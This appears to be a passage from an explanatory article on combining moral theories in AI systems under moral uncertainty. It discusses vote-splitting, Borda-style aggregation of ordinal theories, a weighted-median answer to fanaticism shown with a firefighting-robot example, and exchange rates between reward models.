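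Ecoffet and Lehman also found that splitting a theory into variants can change the outcome of a vote, which matters for anyone who divides morality into principles. Suppose theories receive budgets in proportion to their probabilities, and the number of votes is the square root of the amount spent. Utilitarianism at 60% gets 0.77 votes and beats deontology at 40%, which gets 0.63. If deontology is split into two variants at 20% each with the same preferences, together they get 0.89 votes and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by giving theories equal budgets and scaling their votes by probability instead. Developers face a simpler version of the problem when they give overlapping reward models equal weight, as in the earlier example of toxicity and harm.

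### Mixing scales and limiting extremes

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) describes a system that treats some moral theories as interval-scaled and others as only ordinal. The system uses three language models, trained to judge actions by utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics respectively. The utilitarian model outputs a score for each action, while the deontological model outputs the probability that the action is permissible.

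Takeshita and colleagues point out that a probability isn't a measure of choiceworthiness. A model may assign a 99% probability to a white lie being wrong and only 60% to a much graver act being wrong. For theories that only rank actions, the system therefore keeps just the order of the outputs and applies a version of the Borda count, in which an action's score is the number of actions ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. It then divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation and adds them with equal weights.

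The combined system was right 82.3% of the time on a test of everyday moral judgements, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. Takeshita and colleagues expected combining several models to bring an improvement by itself, so the result doesn't show that they chose the right scales. They also asked three philosophy doctoral students to assess pairs of actions. The system's verdicts fitted the students' judgements on 14 of 16 pairs, compared with 13 for Delphi, an earlier system trained directly on everyday moral judgements.

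The pairs couldn't test how the system treated scales. The system normalised scores over the actions under consideration. With two actions and equal weights, this amounts to a majority vote unless a theory scores both actions equally, so it makes no difference whether the theories provide intervals or only an order.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) assumes the opposite, that theories are fully comparable and share a meaningful zero. It shows that expected choiceworthiness can still let a very improbable theory determine the choice. In its example, a firefighting robot has time to help in only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that the left-hand room contains four people.

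| Theory | Probability | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontological | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −101 | **−12** |

The robot goes to the right-hand room because of a theory with a probability of 1%. Szabo and colleagues instead propose the weighted median, which is the middle score when each theory is weighted by its probability. They prove that extreme scores from an improbable theory can't control the result. Under the weighted median, the robot follows the utilitarian theory and goes left.

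The median doesn't help if the scales are incomparable, because finding the middle score requires comparing levels. With two theories, the median also follows whichever has a probability above one half, however much is at stake under the other. The example may not show a fault in expected choiceworthiness, either. If −10,000 measures stakes in the same unit as −1, even a 1% chance of avoiding such a loss is worth a lot. If someone chose the number only to express a strong prohibition, the problem is again that the unit is arbitrary.

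### Stating the exchange rate

For researchers who think a common scale exists but is hard to find, Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest asking people for choiceworthiness scores directly, or asking them what an agent should do in various situations and inferring the scale from their answers.

To add interval-scale scores, a developer needs one exchange rate for each reward model after the first, or 88 rates for the 89 criteria that Gaebler and colleagues used. Taking the minimum requires two judgements for each additional model, because the developer has to align its offset as well as its unit. For example, the developer might judge that a barely acceptable level of helpfulness is as good as a barely acceptable level of safety, and then match two higher levels in the same way.

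The price is that someone has to make these judgements and defend them, and different people may give different answers.

Asking people for exchange rates also gives evidence of whether the principles share a unit. Suppose people judge that one point of harm avoidance is worth two points of helpfulness, and that one point of helpfulness is worth three points of politeness. If the principles share a unit, people should accept six points of politeness for one point of harm avoidance when asked directly, and the rate should be the same for mild and severe harms. If their answers depart from this pattern by much more than ordinary inconsistency would explain, no weighted sum of those scores can represent their judgements.
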